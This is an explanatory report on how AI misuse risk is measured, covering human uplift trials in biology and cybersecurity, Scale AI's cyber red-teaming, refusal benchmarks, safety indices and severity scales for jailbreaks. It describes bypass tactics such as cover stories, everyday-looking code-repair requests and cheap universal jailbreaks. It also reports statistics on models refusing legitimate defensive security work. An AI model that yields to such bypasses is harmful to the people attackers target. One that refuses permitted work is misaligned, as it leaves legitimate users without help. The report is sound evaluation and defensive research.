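| | Successes with AI | Successes without AI | 95% interval for the risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual trial | 4 of 77 | 5 of 76 | 0.22 to 2.83 |
| Ten times as many people | 40 of 770 | 50 of 760 | 0.53 to 1.18 |
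| Same number of people, easier tasks | 40 of 77 | 50 of 76 | 0.60 to 1.03 |

Easier tasks would have narrowed the interval more than recruiting 1,377 extra people, at a fraction of the cost, but they might have resembled the real danger less. The tasks were harder than the researchers expected. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted completion rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it, and both predictions were far too high.

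Given the low completion rate, Hong and colleagues calculated that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success if AI really had that effect. This chance is the trial's statistical power. The odds are successes divided by failures, so doubling them would raise a 6.6% success rate to about 12.4%.

Company trials have often been much smaller. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) found that only Anthropic, out of seven leading developers, had reported a trial with human participants. In that trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, some with the help of a Claude model without safeguards, and the accounting firm Deloitte graded the plans. With groups that small, only a very large effect can be distinguished from chance. Suppose ten people attempt a pass-or-fail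 task with AI and ten without, and five pass with AI and two without. That is a gain of 30 percentage points, yet chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in AI's favour about 17% of the time. *STREAM (ChemBio)* therefore recommends that developers state what a small trial does and does not have the statistical power to show.

### Larger effects on computer-based tasks

Zhang and colleagues found a much clearer effect. Across eight sets of biology problems, AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high with AI (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and even the low end of that interval is a substantial gain. The paper describes novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure applies to the odds, and accuracy rose by a factor of roughly 3.5.

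Only ten people in the trial did the written and multiple-choice problems, switching between working with and without AI in a fixed order, so the results may reflect their particular habits. Some also found questions from two of the public tests online. Neither weakness seems likely to explain an effect this large.

Novices with AI scored higher than experts on three of the four tests that the experts had also taken. On one virology test, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, while experts scored 22.2%. However, the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

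The models working alone often outscored novices using them, by 49.2% to 25.3% on one test. Many novices evidently failed to get the models' best answers or did not trust those answers when they got them, so a trial can underestimate what a more practised user would gain. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), a framework for measuring harmful uplift, therefore recommends that developers publish separate scores for people alone, the model alone and people with the model.

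AI made no clear difference in one set of long problems. People without it averaged 58.2% and people with it 53.4%. The researchers had given everyone the main scientific paper needed, and suspect that this removed most of AI's advantage, which had been in finding the information. This is plausible but uncertain, because the instructions also lacked a required section and models refused some requests.

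Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of the people with AI gave no indication of difficulty in getting past the models' safeguards, and conclude that safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use. The evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because the figure comes from what participants wrote about their work and counts someone who never met a refusal the same as someone who easily got around one. Many of the questions may have looked like ordinary academic biology, which safeguards are supposed to allow. For dual-use knowledge, this may be a bigger problem than any clever bypass, because the safeguards would have nothing suspicious to detect.

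### Why laboratory and computer results differ

Answering a question, writing a plan and carrying it out need different skills. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* describes an AISI study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory plan, compared with people who had only the internet. But a written plan doesn't provide the practical skill that comes from hands-on work. Hong and colleagues add that novices may not recognise bad advice or know what to ask next, whereas benchmark questions come from experts who already use the right terms.

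A gain in planning can also be hard to detect in the final results. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI raises the share of novices with a sound plan from 40% to 80%, but only one in ten people with a sound plan can carry it out. Overall success would then rise from 4% to 8%, a change that a trial with 77 people in each group could easily miss. The two biology trials may therefore conflict less than their main results suggest.

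A later analysis of participants' notebooks and conversations with the models indicates that hands-on skill was not the only obstacle in the laboratory trial (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). In one task, people had to work out at a computer which materials to use before starting the practical work. The original study counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, but only 12 completed the task, so it looked as though most had failed at the practical work.

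But many of the 56 had requested several options, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had a plan that could have worked. Among them, the success rate in the practical stage was 41%, not the 21% calculated from the original count. The people who planned well may also have been more careful in the practical work, so the others might not have done as well even with a better plan. Still, many of the errors came from the models' advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of them. The researchers come from RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation whose staff also worked on the computer-based trial.

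### Trials in cybersecurity

Early results for hacking were small, although one might expect larger effects than in biology because hacking needs no laboratory. In Meta's 2024 study, employees spent an hour on a hacking exercise without AI and then an hour on a similar one with the company's Llama 3 405B model. Novices completed 22% more phases of the attack with the model, and experts completed 6% fewer. Neither difference was statistically significant, and no novice finished a whole exercise.

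Because everyone used the model second, the study could not separate the model's help from the effect of practice. Novices may have improved in the second hour because of what they had learned in the first. Wan and colleagues also mention factors that could have lowered performance in the second hour, such as sessions that ran into scheduled meetings. If half the volunteers had used the model first, these effects would largely have cancelled out.

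The RAND trial was properly randomised and used newer models. Participants attempted three simulated attacks from start to finish, and completion rates generally did not differ significantly between those with and without AI. Nearly everyone in both groups failed the harder attacks, so those attacks could show little about how much AI helps. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for people with technical backgrounds.

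In a trial of this size, an 18-point gain can fall short of statistical significance once researchers divide participants by skill. Suppose that 39 novices work with AI and 39 without, and that 48% of the first group and 30% of the second finish. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −3 to +39 points, which includes both no effect and an effect that would more than double the number of successful attackers.

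Novices gained most on the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that the model gave people enough basic skill or motivation to keep going. They also report that novices who finished were 2.2 times faster with AI, though this was not significant either. That comparison leaves out everyone who failed, which makes it less reliable. If AI helped some slower people finish who would otherwise have given up, they would lower the AI group's average speed and hide part of the benefit.

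The models' safeguards hindered people but did not stop them entirely. Half of the participants with AI met a refusal, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up requests. Those requests take meaningful time from a novice with eight hours, but they would matter less to an attacker with months.

AI helps with some parts of security work more than others. In a study by the French research school EURECOM (2025), novices with AI understood unfamiliar programs about as well as experts did. Searching for vulnerabilities was the worst use of the models, because false positives hurt performance and trust.

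### Evidence from real attacks

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed a cyber-espionage campaign in which AI carried out 80–90% of the operation, according to Cisco's *AI Agents and the Impact on Cybersecurity*. Anthropic said the attackers presented harmful work to the model as legitimate.

The percentage describes how the attackers divided the work between themselves and the model, not how much uplift the model gave them. A skilled group might have been able to carry out the same attack without the model, using more staff and time. In that case the model only saved labour, though this can still be dangerous if it lets the group attack more organisations. There is no comparable campaign without AI to show whether the model did more than save labour.

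Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), of Anthropic, later analysed 832 accounts involved in malicious cyber activity and found that attackers used AI in the later, more complex stages of their operations. The sample included only banned accounts with enough detail to study, so it may not represent attackers who avoided detection or used other companies' models. It does show that real attackers find AI useful beyond the early steps where RAND's novices gained most.

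### How quickly the results age

RAND published its cyber trial on May 28, 2026. Four weeks later, it published a retest that made the trial's main finding out of date. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same exercises to Claude Code running Sonnet and Opus 4.6, models that anyone could use. Claude Code solved each exercise in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, from simple prompts that contained no meaningful security knowledge. People with 2025 chatbots had almost never solved the harder exercises in eight hours.

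The change was partly in the models and partly in how people used them. An agent like Claude Code runs commands itself, so a novice doesn't have to understand and carry out advice, as they would with a chatbot. In the retest, people had to help only a little, when a process stalled. One success, though, built on progress that a different model had left on the target system.

Both the exercises and the models become outdated, so Sperisen and colleagues recommend new tests with active defenders. Even much harder tests may not stay useful for long, because OpenAI's models have already solved AISI's hardest range.

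Results from biology trials also lag behind current models. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, but its results appeared in February 2026. The available models also changed during the trial. Participants gained access to GPT-5 on day 28 of 39 and to Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, so the result does not describe any single set of models. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends fixing the model version for the whole study. This makes the result easier to interpret, but the model will be even older by publication.

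Large trials are slow to organise. The laboratory trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, according to METR (2026), an AI evaluation organisation. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, is a METR researcher. METR thinks future trials can be faster now that researchers know how to run them, and notes that leading biology benchmarks cost about as much. Finding a team that can do the work may be the harder problem.

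The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that, if a repeat of the laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift, forecasters would associate it with a smaller rise in danger, a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

Researchers can save time by reusing the control group's results and testing only the new models, as RAND did. This works because novices' performance with the internet alone changes more slowly than models' capabilities. It saves the most time in cybersecurity, where an agent can attempt the whole exercise by itself. Laboratory trials still need a new group of people to measure each new model's effect, because someone has to do the work by hand.

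## Scale AI's test of cyber misuse requests

Controlled trials are slow and expensive, so testers more often send a model a fixed set of requests and count how many it answers. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes such a test by Scale AI, an American company that evaluates models. The paper recommends judging the user's request separately from the model's response, which helps testers notice when an ordinary request produces a dangerous answer.

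### The requests and the results

In September 2026, Scale sent six models 1,849 requests for help with cyber misuse. People wrote the requests, which covered eight kinds of attacker skill and used 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. Each was a single message with no follow-up. Another language model judged the answers, and counted one as a violation if it was offensive in orientation and specific enough to act on. The published summary describes the tested models only by type:

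| | Violation rate | Violations in 1,849 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Leading open-weight model | 44% | About 814 |
| Every closed frontier model | Under 16% | At most 295 |
| Two best closed models | Under 1% | At most 18 |

For a random sample of this size, the margin of error on 44% is about 2 percentage points, so chance cannot explain these gaps. The choice of requests and the judge's mistakes are bigger sources of uncertainty.

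The 44% is also the highest rate of any model Scale tested, so it does not represent open-weight models in general. In December, Arena, a company that ranks AI models, tested 15 models as agents with tools in a sandbox without internet access. 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, says Arena picked 735 harmful requests from 180,000 real conversations and ran each five times per model. The models complied in about 15% of runs on average, with rates from 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash.

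Part of the gap between open and closed models may come from the software around them. A closed model usually comes with its developer's classifiers, while anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without any. *RefusalBench*, a test of biology research requests, found in May 2026 that 19 frontier models refused between 0.1% and 94.6% of the same requests. Nearly all of Anthropic's strict refusals carried the same policy code, which suggests they came from the company's service rather than the model itself. Scale's figures may therefore be a better guide to what an attacker can get from each product than to how well each developer trained its model.

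Scale does this kind of testing for AI developers, businesses and government bodies. It benefits if readers conclude that models need more testing, and some of the developers it compares may be its customers.

### Scoring the request and the answer separately

Scale's graders score a request before they read the answer, because the same request can look innocent or malicious depending on how harmful the answer is. They also disregard cover stories, such as a claim to be a security professional, and consider only what the user wants the model to do.

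They assess the answer by what the user would still have to supply to cause harm. A user who receives an explanation of an attack still has to write the code and find a target, while one who receives working code only has to find a target.

Both scores have several levels, but the method is easiest to see with two levels each:

| | Harmless answer | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmless request** | A developer asks for help with a broken login page, and the model repairs it. | A developer asks for a check of some code, and the model returns a working attack on it. |
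| **Harmful request** | Someone asks for help breaking into a named company, and the model refuses. | Someone asks for help breaking into a named company, and the model supplies a method. |

A test made only of openly harmful requests covers just the bottom row. Suppose, with invented figures, that two models both refuse all 1,000 openly harmful requests, but when given 1,000 ordinary coding requests, one never returns attack code and the other returns it 30 times. Both would score perfectly on the test, although an attacker could get attack code from the second model by asking for what looks like everyday work. To find the difference, a tester has to include harmless requests and examine the models' replies.

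The open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro complied in only 8.4% of runs in Arena's test, but it refused none of the tasks when AISI had it attack simulated company networks. One likely reason is that Arena chose requests that a model ought to refuse, while AISI set exercises on practice systems. The two tests also used different software, so the comparison only suggests that the type of request can matter this much.

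Scale judges an answer more strictly if the request was openly harmful. Describing a method counts as a failure if the user has named a victim, but an answer to a defensive question fails only if it provides something like working attack code. The severity rating also depends on both scores. For example, the same working scanner is a medium finding if the user asked to check their own code and a critical one if the user named a target.

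This is a reasonable way to judge a model's discretion, because a request that names a victim is hard to interpret innocently. It is a worse way to judge danger, because the scanner is equally useful to an attacker in both cases. An attacker can also falsely claim to own the code, and a grader cannot check this from a single message. A developer that fixed critical findings first would fix the bypasses that look like everyday work last.

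Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, propose a method that depends less on how the user presents the request. The researchers, most of them from Irregular, found that three frontier models refused one request and accepted another that asked for identical actions but had a different introduction. Their framework ignores the stated purpose and rates how much of an attack the model would carry out by complying:

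- Checking code for syntax errors contributes nothing.
- Checking it for common security flaws contributes a little, because an attacker would still have to exploit them.
- Writing an exploit for each flaw is a meaningful contribution.
- Finding targets and running the exploits against them is close to a complete attack.

The framework then weighs this contribution against the benefit to defenders and how often legitimate users make such requests. It also accounts for how much harm the attack could do and how much expertise it requires.

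Both methods help describe the Amazon researchers' report on Fable 5. The repair request appeared harmless, and the repaired code contributed only a little to a possible attack. The code that Anthropic said demonstrated an exploit would count as a meaningful contribution if it worked. The rule behind Scale's published percentages might have missed the repairs, because a repair is not offensive in orientation even when it reveals a serious flaw.

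### Why refusing legitimate work counts as a failure

Scale also marks a model down for refusing a legitimate request. Oathout and colleagues argue that most people who ask for security help are developers, students and defenders, and that attackers can turn to a more permissive model if one refuses them. Refusing to explain how a common scanning tool works therefore deprives developers of help without protecting anyone.

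The argument is convincing for common tools but weaker for a flaw that only one closed model can find, because an attacker cannot switch to a more permissive model. Refusing also denies defenders help they cannot get elsewhere, so both the benefit and the harm of refusing grow as the model gets further ahead of others.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), by another team at Scale, measured how often models refuse to help defenders. It used 2,390 requests from a competition in which students defend live systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, but three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them. The models refused 43.8% of requests for help with hardening, which means configuring a system to make it harder to attack, and none of the requests for help with analysing logs.

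The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the others. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation or a defensive role, compared with 11.6% of those that did not. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to treat such statements as a sign of trickery, since attackers make them too. Requests with such wording may also differ from the rest in other ways, so these comparisons alone do not prove that the wording caused the refusals.

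These models are too old for their rates to describe current products, though security workers made similar complaints about Fable 5's wide safety margin. The finding on authorisation also shows a difficulty with refusal training, since a model that accepts every claim of permission is easy to deceive, but one that treats every claim as suspect penalises honest users for explaining themselves.

Testers can measure excessive refusal by pairing harmful requests with harmless ones on the same subject. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* describes an early set of 450 prompts, some of which only sound dangerous, but models now do too well on it for the results to distinguish between them. Scale writes four versions of a prompt on each topic, in order of increasing risk, and checks that the model becomes more cautious with each one, so a model that refused or answered all four would fail.

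FORTRESS, an earlier Scale test of national security and public safety risks, scores models separately on harmful content and on refusing harmless requests. Lower is better on both. According to 2025 figures listed by Steel, a site that collects AI benchmark results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro on harmful content (14.09 out of 100, compared with 66.29) but worse on excessive refusal (21.8, compared with 1.4). Which model was better overall depends on how much harm the answers could do and how valuable the refused work was.

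### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

On December 1, 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis launched an index that combines both kinds of mistake in one number. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) describes it as a weighted mean of the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless requests it answers. The refusal rate for harmful requests counts for more because the index covers harms that nearly everyone condemns.

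The index has five components. Four come from public tests:

- **FORTRESS** contains over 1,010 adversarial prompts written by experts, 500 of them public, according to Scale AI.
- **CyberSecEval** belongs to the same series as Meta's 2024 study of employees.
- **OR-Bench** has one set of harmless prompts on sensitive subjects and another of truly toxic ones, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* explains.
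- **Iris Safety** is the other public test.

Artificial Analysis made the fifth component itself, to check whether a model's refusals hold up against common adversarial techniques.

The effect of the weighting is easiest to see with invented figures. Suppose that refusals count for two thirds of the score and that the index is an ordinary average:

score = (2 × share of harmful requests refused + share of harmless requests answered) ÷ 3

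| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% | 67 |
| Answers everything | 0% | 100% | 33 |
| Cautious model | 99% | 70% | 89 |
| Permissive model | 86% | 96% | 89 |
| Accurate model | 92% | 96% | 93 |

A model cannot get a top score by refusing everything. The cautious and permissive models get the same combined score, although the permissive one answers 14 times as many harmful requests. A hospital choosing a model for its reception desk might prefer a different one from a company choosing a model to review code, so readers need both rates as well as the combined score.

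Some other public scores count harmful answers but not needless refusals. The misuse benchmarks in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measure how often attempts to get help with chemical or biological weapons succeed. GPT-6.2 Astra's rates were 1.4% and 2.9%, and Gemini 4 Neon's were 5.7% and 6.2%. A model that refused every request would score a perfect 0%. This matters less for weapons than for security work, because few people have a legitimate reason to ask for help with these weapons.

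Artificial Analysis chose to limit its index at first to harms that have no legitimate use, and plans to add more nuanced ones later. The index's cyber component covers offensive work, so a good score is weak evidence of how a model handles dual-use requests such as code repair. If the harmless half of the test checks only that the model answered, a harmful answer to a harmless request would raise the score.

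Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services and runs open-weight models without classifiers, to imitate what a motivated attacker would do. A company that adds its own classifiers to an open-weight model may therefore get a safer product than the index suggests. Scale made one of the index's components and supported the risk taxonomy that Artificial Analysis published with it, so the index is not fully independent of Scale's approach to testing.

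### How to grade the answers

Scale writes down what it will test and what counts as a violation before it begins, because two reviewers can read the same conversation and disagree about whether the model did anything wrong. This matters most for code, since coding is among the most common legitimate uses of AI. Setting the rule in advance also stops testers from adjusting it after seeing the results. Such a rule could also have settled the disagreement between Anthropic and Moussouris over whether the repair request to Fable 5 was a bypass.

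Written rules still leave room for judgement. Linder and colleagues report that their experts disagreed about how much skill one particular task required, and they recommend combining labels from several people. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) gives each prompt its own list of four to seven yes-or-no questions, which are easier to answer consistently than a general question about whether a reply is dangerous.

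Having experts grade Scale's test would be expensive, because it produced 11,094 answers and one person would need about 925 hours to read them at five minutes each. A language model can judge them far more cheaply, but its mistakes affect some results more than others. The judge flagged under 1% of the answers from the two best models, so its wrong flags must also be under 1% of their answers. Most of those answers were probably refusals, which are easy to recognise. Long answers with some useful detail are harder to judge. The leading open-weight model's true violation rate would be 55% if the judge missed a fifth of the real violations and flagged nothing wrongly, or 35% if the judge missed nothing but a fifth of its flags were wrong.

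Campbell and colleagues used a program that detected refusals by searching for typical refusal phrases, and three researchers checked 200 of its results. The program counted 100 refusals and the researchers counted 70. They agreed on 160 answers. The program wrongly flagged 35 answers as refusals and missed 5 refusals.

Campbell and colleagues conclude that their published refusal rates are upper bounds. This doesn't necessarily follow, because the program flagged half of the answers in the sample but only 12.2% in the full set. In the sample, 65% of the flagged answers and 5% of the others were real refusals. If the same shares hold in the full set, then

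true refusal rate = (65% × 12.2%) + (5% × 87.8%) ≈ 12.3%

The wrong flags and the missed refusals would almost exactly cancel out. Checking a sample is therefore useful only if readers know how the testers chose the sample.

Reading an answer also does not show whether it would work, because code can look specific enough to act on and still fail when run. Oathout and colleagues recommend testing the model as a coding agent that writes and runs code, then having security experts judge what it built. Even code that fails can help a skilled attacker who can repair it, so expert review is still useful after an automatic test.

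Testing agents also reveals harm that may not show in the final message. In 29.5% of cases in Arena's test, the model refused only after taking some action, so a grader who read only the last message would have recorded a refusal.

### What a violation rate leaves out

The measured violation rate depends on how many times the tester makes each request. When Arena made each request five times, the average share of requests that succeeded at least once was 28.8%, up from about 15% with a single attempt. For MiniMax M3.1 Flash, the share rose from 44.2% to 68.3%. If the runs had been independent, that model would have complied at least once with about 95% of the requests. Its compliance was evidently concentrated on particular requests, and it refused others every time.

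Scale tells its graders to score a whole conversation, because attackers may split a job into parts that each look harmless. But its 1,849 requests were single messages, so the published rates do not show how the models handle jobs split across messages. In the Cisco report *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) found that closed models ranked differently in single-message tests than in longer conversations.

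The test's most important omission is a comparison with what the user could have found elsewhere. Scale uses "capability uplift" to mean how much closer an answer brings the user to causing harm, but it judges this by how much work remains. A working exploit for Log4Shell would therefore score very high, although it would add almost nothing to what is already public. CSIS argues that tests of dangerous capabilities should instead identify which obstacle the model removes for a particular attacker, and how that changes the speed, scale or reliability of an attack.

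Linder and colleagues come closer to including the baseline by rating the expertise that an answer demonstrates. They reason that a simple answer may add little to what an internet search provides. The rating is only a rough substitute, because a difficult exploit may already be public and a simple trick may be new.

Scale could make part of the comparison with the data it already has, because it sent the same requests to open and closed models. If a closed model produced violations on 15% of the requests and the leading open-weight model on 44%, those rates alone would not show how many of the requests in the 15% the open-weight model had also answered. It could have answered all of them, in which case the closed model gave attackers no new kind of help, or none of them.

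Counting the overlap would take little extra work, but it would not be enough, because both models might answer a request for an exploit when only one provides code that works. Experts would need to compare the paired answers, run any code and check what public tools could produce for the same task.

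## Severity scales for safeguard bypasses

Scale AI's test measures how often a model gives harmful answers to a fixed set of requests. A developer that learns of a new bypass must instead judge how serious that one bypass is. In June 2026, Anthropic called the Amazon researchers' bypass minor while US officials treated it as a threat to national security, and they had no agreed scale for comparing their judgements. Anthropic has since drafted one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Project Glasswing partners. It expects a shared standard to help developers decide which findings to deal with first and describe the risk consistently to governments.

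Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can resist every possible prompt. This is a reason to rank bypasses by severity rather than treat each one as an emergency. A severity scale tries to rate how hard a bypass is to find and how much an attacker would gain from it, which the proof does not address.

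### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale rates a bypass on four axes. Capability gain and breadth describe what the bypass gives an attacker, while ease of weaponization and discoverability describe how soon it could lead to a real attack.

| Axis | What it measures | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools | 0: no further than existing tools | 4: expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused |
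| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on | 0: a single vulnerability | Many different offensive tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could get hold of the technique | 0: months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter who keeps it confidential | Full score: already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

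Discoverability also has a middle tier, Mitchell reports, for techniques that testers can find with a standard amount of effort.

Anthropic lowers the score for capability gain, also called uplift, if the model's output is unreliable, because an attacker who has to pick out the few correct answers is still supplying the expertise. Capability gain concerns expertise in security, whereas ease of weaponization concerns skill at using language models. For example, a technique that takes a week of expert prompting but produces an exploit few people could write would score high on gain and low on ease. A technique that gets a model to explain a textbook attack with a sentence copied from a website would have the opposite scores.

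Graders add the four scores and convert the total into one of five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). A total of zero gives CJS-0, and the highest totals give CJS-4. Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below it. If each level were four times as serious, a critical bypass would be 64 times as serious as a low one.

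If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the bypass gets CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known the technique is. In all other cases, the total sets a floor. Graders may raise the level if they think the total understates the danger, but they may not lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it:

- A single output is dangerous enough by itself, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software.
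- The developer has no way to fix the problem soon.
- The bypass becomes much worse in combination with another one.

In Anthropic's worked examples, a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks gets CJS-4, the highest rating. A request that yields an SQL injection, a common attack on databases, gets CJS-0, the lowest, if the same material is in ordinary tutorials.

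### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Three of the examples apply the scale to Log4Shell, the logging flaw from December 2021. In each, someone uses a bypass to make a model find the flaw. Two are set at that time, on the assumption that no other tool or model could find it, and the third is set in the present.

The uplift formula shows why the ratings differ. The percentages here are invented:

| | December 2021 | Today |
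|---|---|---|
| What the model does | Finds Log4Shell | Finds Log4Shell |
| Success with the model and public tools | 90% | 100% |
| Success with public tools alone | 0% | 100% |
| Uplift | 90 points | 0 points |
| Capability gain | Above zero | Zero |
| Rating | More severe | CJS-0 |

The model is no less capable in the last column, but the bypass no longer adds anything.

The rule against lowering a level applies only within a single assessment. The Log4Shell examples don't violate it because they are separate assessments, each based on the tools available at the time. A developer that wanted to keep its ratings current would have to repeat the comparison as public tools improved.

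The scale measures how much a bypass adds to the danger, so a rating can fall while the total danger rises. Even when the rating is zero, the flaw can still be harmful. A company that never patched its logging component is still exposed, and an attacker can find it with a free scanner. Ratings can also fall as other models improve. For example, the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro has matched Claude Mythos 5 on some simulated attacks. A bypass that made Fable 5 carry out those attacks would probably have shown a large capability gain in July. By December the gain would have been much smaller, because attackers had obtained a similar capability elsewhere.

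### Rating the "fix this code" report

As an illustration, the scale can be applied to the Amazon researchers' report on Fable 5. The rating depends almost entirely on whether weaker models can really match what Fable 5 produced:

| | Weaker models match the result | Weaker models do not match it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | 1 to 4 |
| Breadth | Not scored | Above 0, if the request works on many programs |
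| Ease of weaponization | Not scored | Uncertain: the request is short, but skilled people did further work |
| Discoverability | Not scored | Full, once the press had printed the phrase |
| Level | CJS-0 | CJS-1 or higher |

Anthropic's rerun of the tasks on eight other models supports the left-hand column. But a score of zero is hard to justify without success rates, because the scale accounts for how reliable the output is. If the other models found the flaws only occasionally, or reported them among many false alarms, Fable 5 would have saved an attacker some expert work, so its capability gain would be above zero.

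Graders would also have to decide whether to rate the technique or the outputs in the report. The flaws in those outputs were minor, and other models could find them. The technique might also have led Fable 5 to flaws that no other model could find, and no published test has ruled this out. The scale allows graders to raise a rating for a particularly dangerous output, but only if they have seen one.

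Discoverability is hard to score for a request this ordinary. In early June, a trusted reporter was keeping the technique confidential, which would give it a score of zero, but it was so easy to find that it could also get the full score, as if it were public. The full score makes more sense, because an attacker who has never heard of the report could still ask a model to fix some code.

The option to raise a rating if there is no quick fix could also have affected the outcome. A grader who agreed with Moussouris that no real fix was possible would have had a reason to give a higher rating, at least until Anthropic retrained its classifier.

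A bypass that looks like everyday work will usually score high on ease and discoverability, because the attacker only has to ask. The smallest change in capability gain can therefore have a large effect on the severity rating. Suppose for simplicity that every axis runs from 0 to 4, and that a bypass scores 3 for breadth, 3 for ease and 4 for discoverability. A capability gain of 1 brings the total to 11 out of 16, but with a gain of 0 the other scores no longer count and the bypass is rated informational.

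### What the CVSS ratings for software flaws can teach

Anthropic modelled its scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. Software companies, security teams and regulators have used CVSS as a shared measure for nearly two decades.

The two systems treat Log4Shell very differently. Its CVSS base score is 10, the maximum, and did not fall when scanners became able to detect the flaw. A CVSS base score describes the flaw itself, such as whether an attacker can reach it over a network and how much damage would follow. The CJS scale is used to rate a way of getting something from a model, so raters have to consider where else an attacker could get the same thing.

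Resilient Cyber thinks the CJS axes are a good start but warns against repeating the mistakes people made with CVSS. Organisations used CVSS base scores to decide which flaws to fix first, even though the scores do not show whether attackers are using a flaw or whether the affected system is exposed to the internet. Resilient Cyber cites research which found that relying on CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing flaws at random. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, has since replaced its CVSS-based repair rules for federal agencies with a decision framework that considers more context. Another system, EPSS, estimates the chance that someone will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days.

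The CJS axes have a similar gap: they don't measure whether attackers are already using the bypass. They also leave out what the model can access. The same technique is much more dangerous against a model that controls a company's servers than against one that answers customer-service questions. A developer cannot know every customer's setup, so each customer would have to adjust the severity score for its own. Resilient Cyber points out that most organisations never made such adjustments to CVSS scores.

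OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, is developing AIVSS, a broader scoring system for AI flaws that covers bypasses as well as problems such as poisoned training data. The Resilient Cyber article, written by a founding member of AIVSS, calls it the most natural home for a scale like Anthropic's.

### 0DIN's score and FAR.AI's cost measure

0DIN, which pays researchers for bypasses, had a severity score before Anthropic published its draft. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes the score, which rates a technique from 0 to 10. Thal (2026) explains in *JEF Framework Expansion* that part of the score comes from tests that rate a model's output from 0 to 100 by how much prohibited content it contains. The tests cover subjects such as illicit drugs, chemical and biological threats and copyright violations. 0DIN accepts a result for a bounty if it reaches the test's threshold,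 for example 70%.

Rating the content is quick and repeatable, since a researcher can run the test before submitting anything. But the rating measures how much of the prohibited material the model produces, not how much that material adds to what is already public. A model that reproduced a long copyrighted text perfectly could get a high rating even if the text were on a thousand websites. This is reasonable for copyright, where the copying is itself the harm, but it would be misleading for a software flaw like Log4Shell, where nearly all the danger depends on what attackers can already do.

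The research organisation FAR.AI instead measures the cost of finding a bypass. In July 2026, it tested four leading models under identical conditions and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that bypassing the safeguards on either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300, while those on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood testing.

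A price is easier to interpret than a score of 3 for discoverability, and developers can track its rise as their safeguards improve. But a model that resists bypasses in one test may fail in another. Days later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, mentioned a universal bypass that had got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Gleave is FAR.AI's chief executive, so he presumably saw no contradiction between the two results. FAR.AI was also looking for reliable help with attacks, so a request to repair code might not count as a success even if it revealed a flaw.

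Only the first person to find a bypass pays the cost of finding it. If someone spends $300 on a technique and posts it online, and 1,000 people copy it, the average cost is 30 cents. The CJS scale accounts for this by giving the maximum discoverability score to anything already public. FAR.AI's figure is more precise about cost than the CJS draft, in which "months of specialist work" could mean $10,000 or $1 million.

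| | What it rates | Result | Does it subtract what attackers already have? |
|---|---|---|---|
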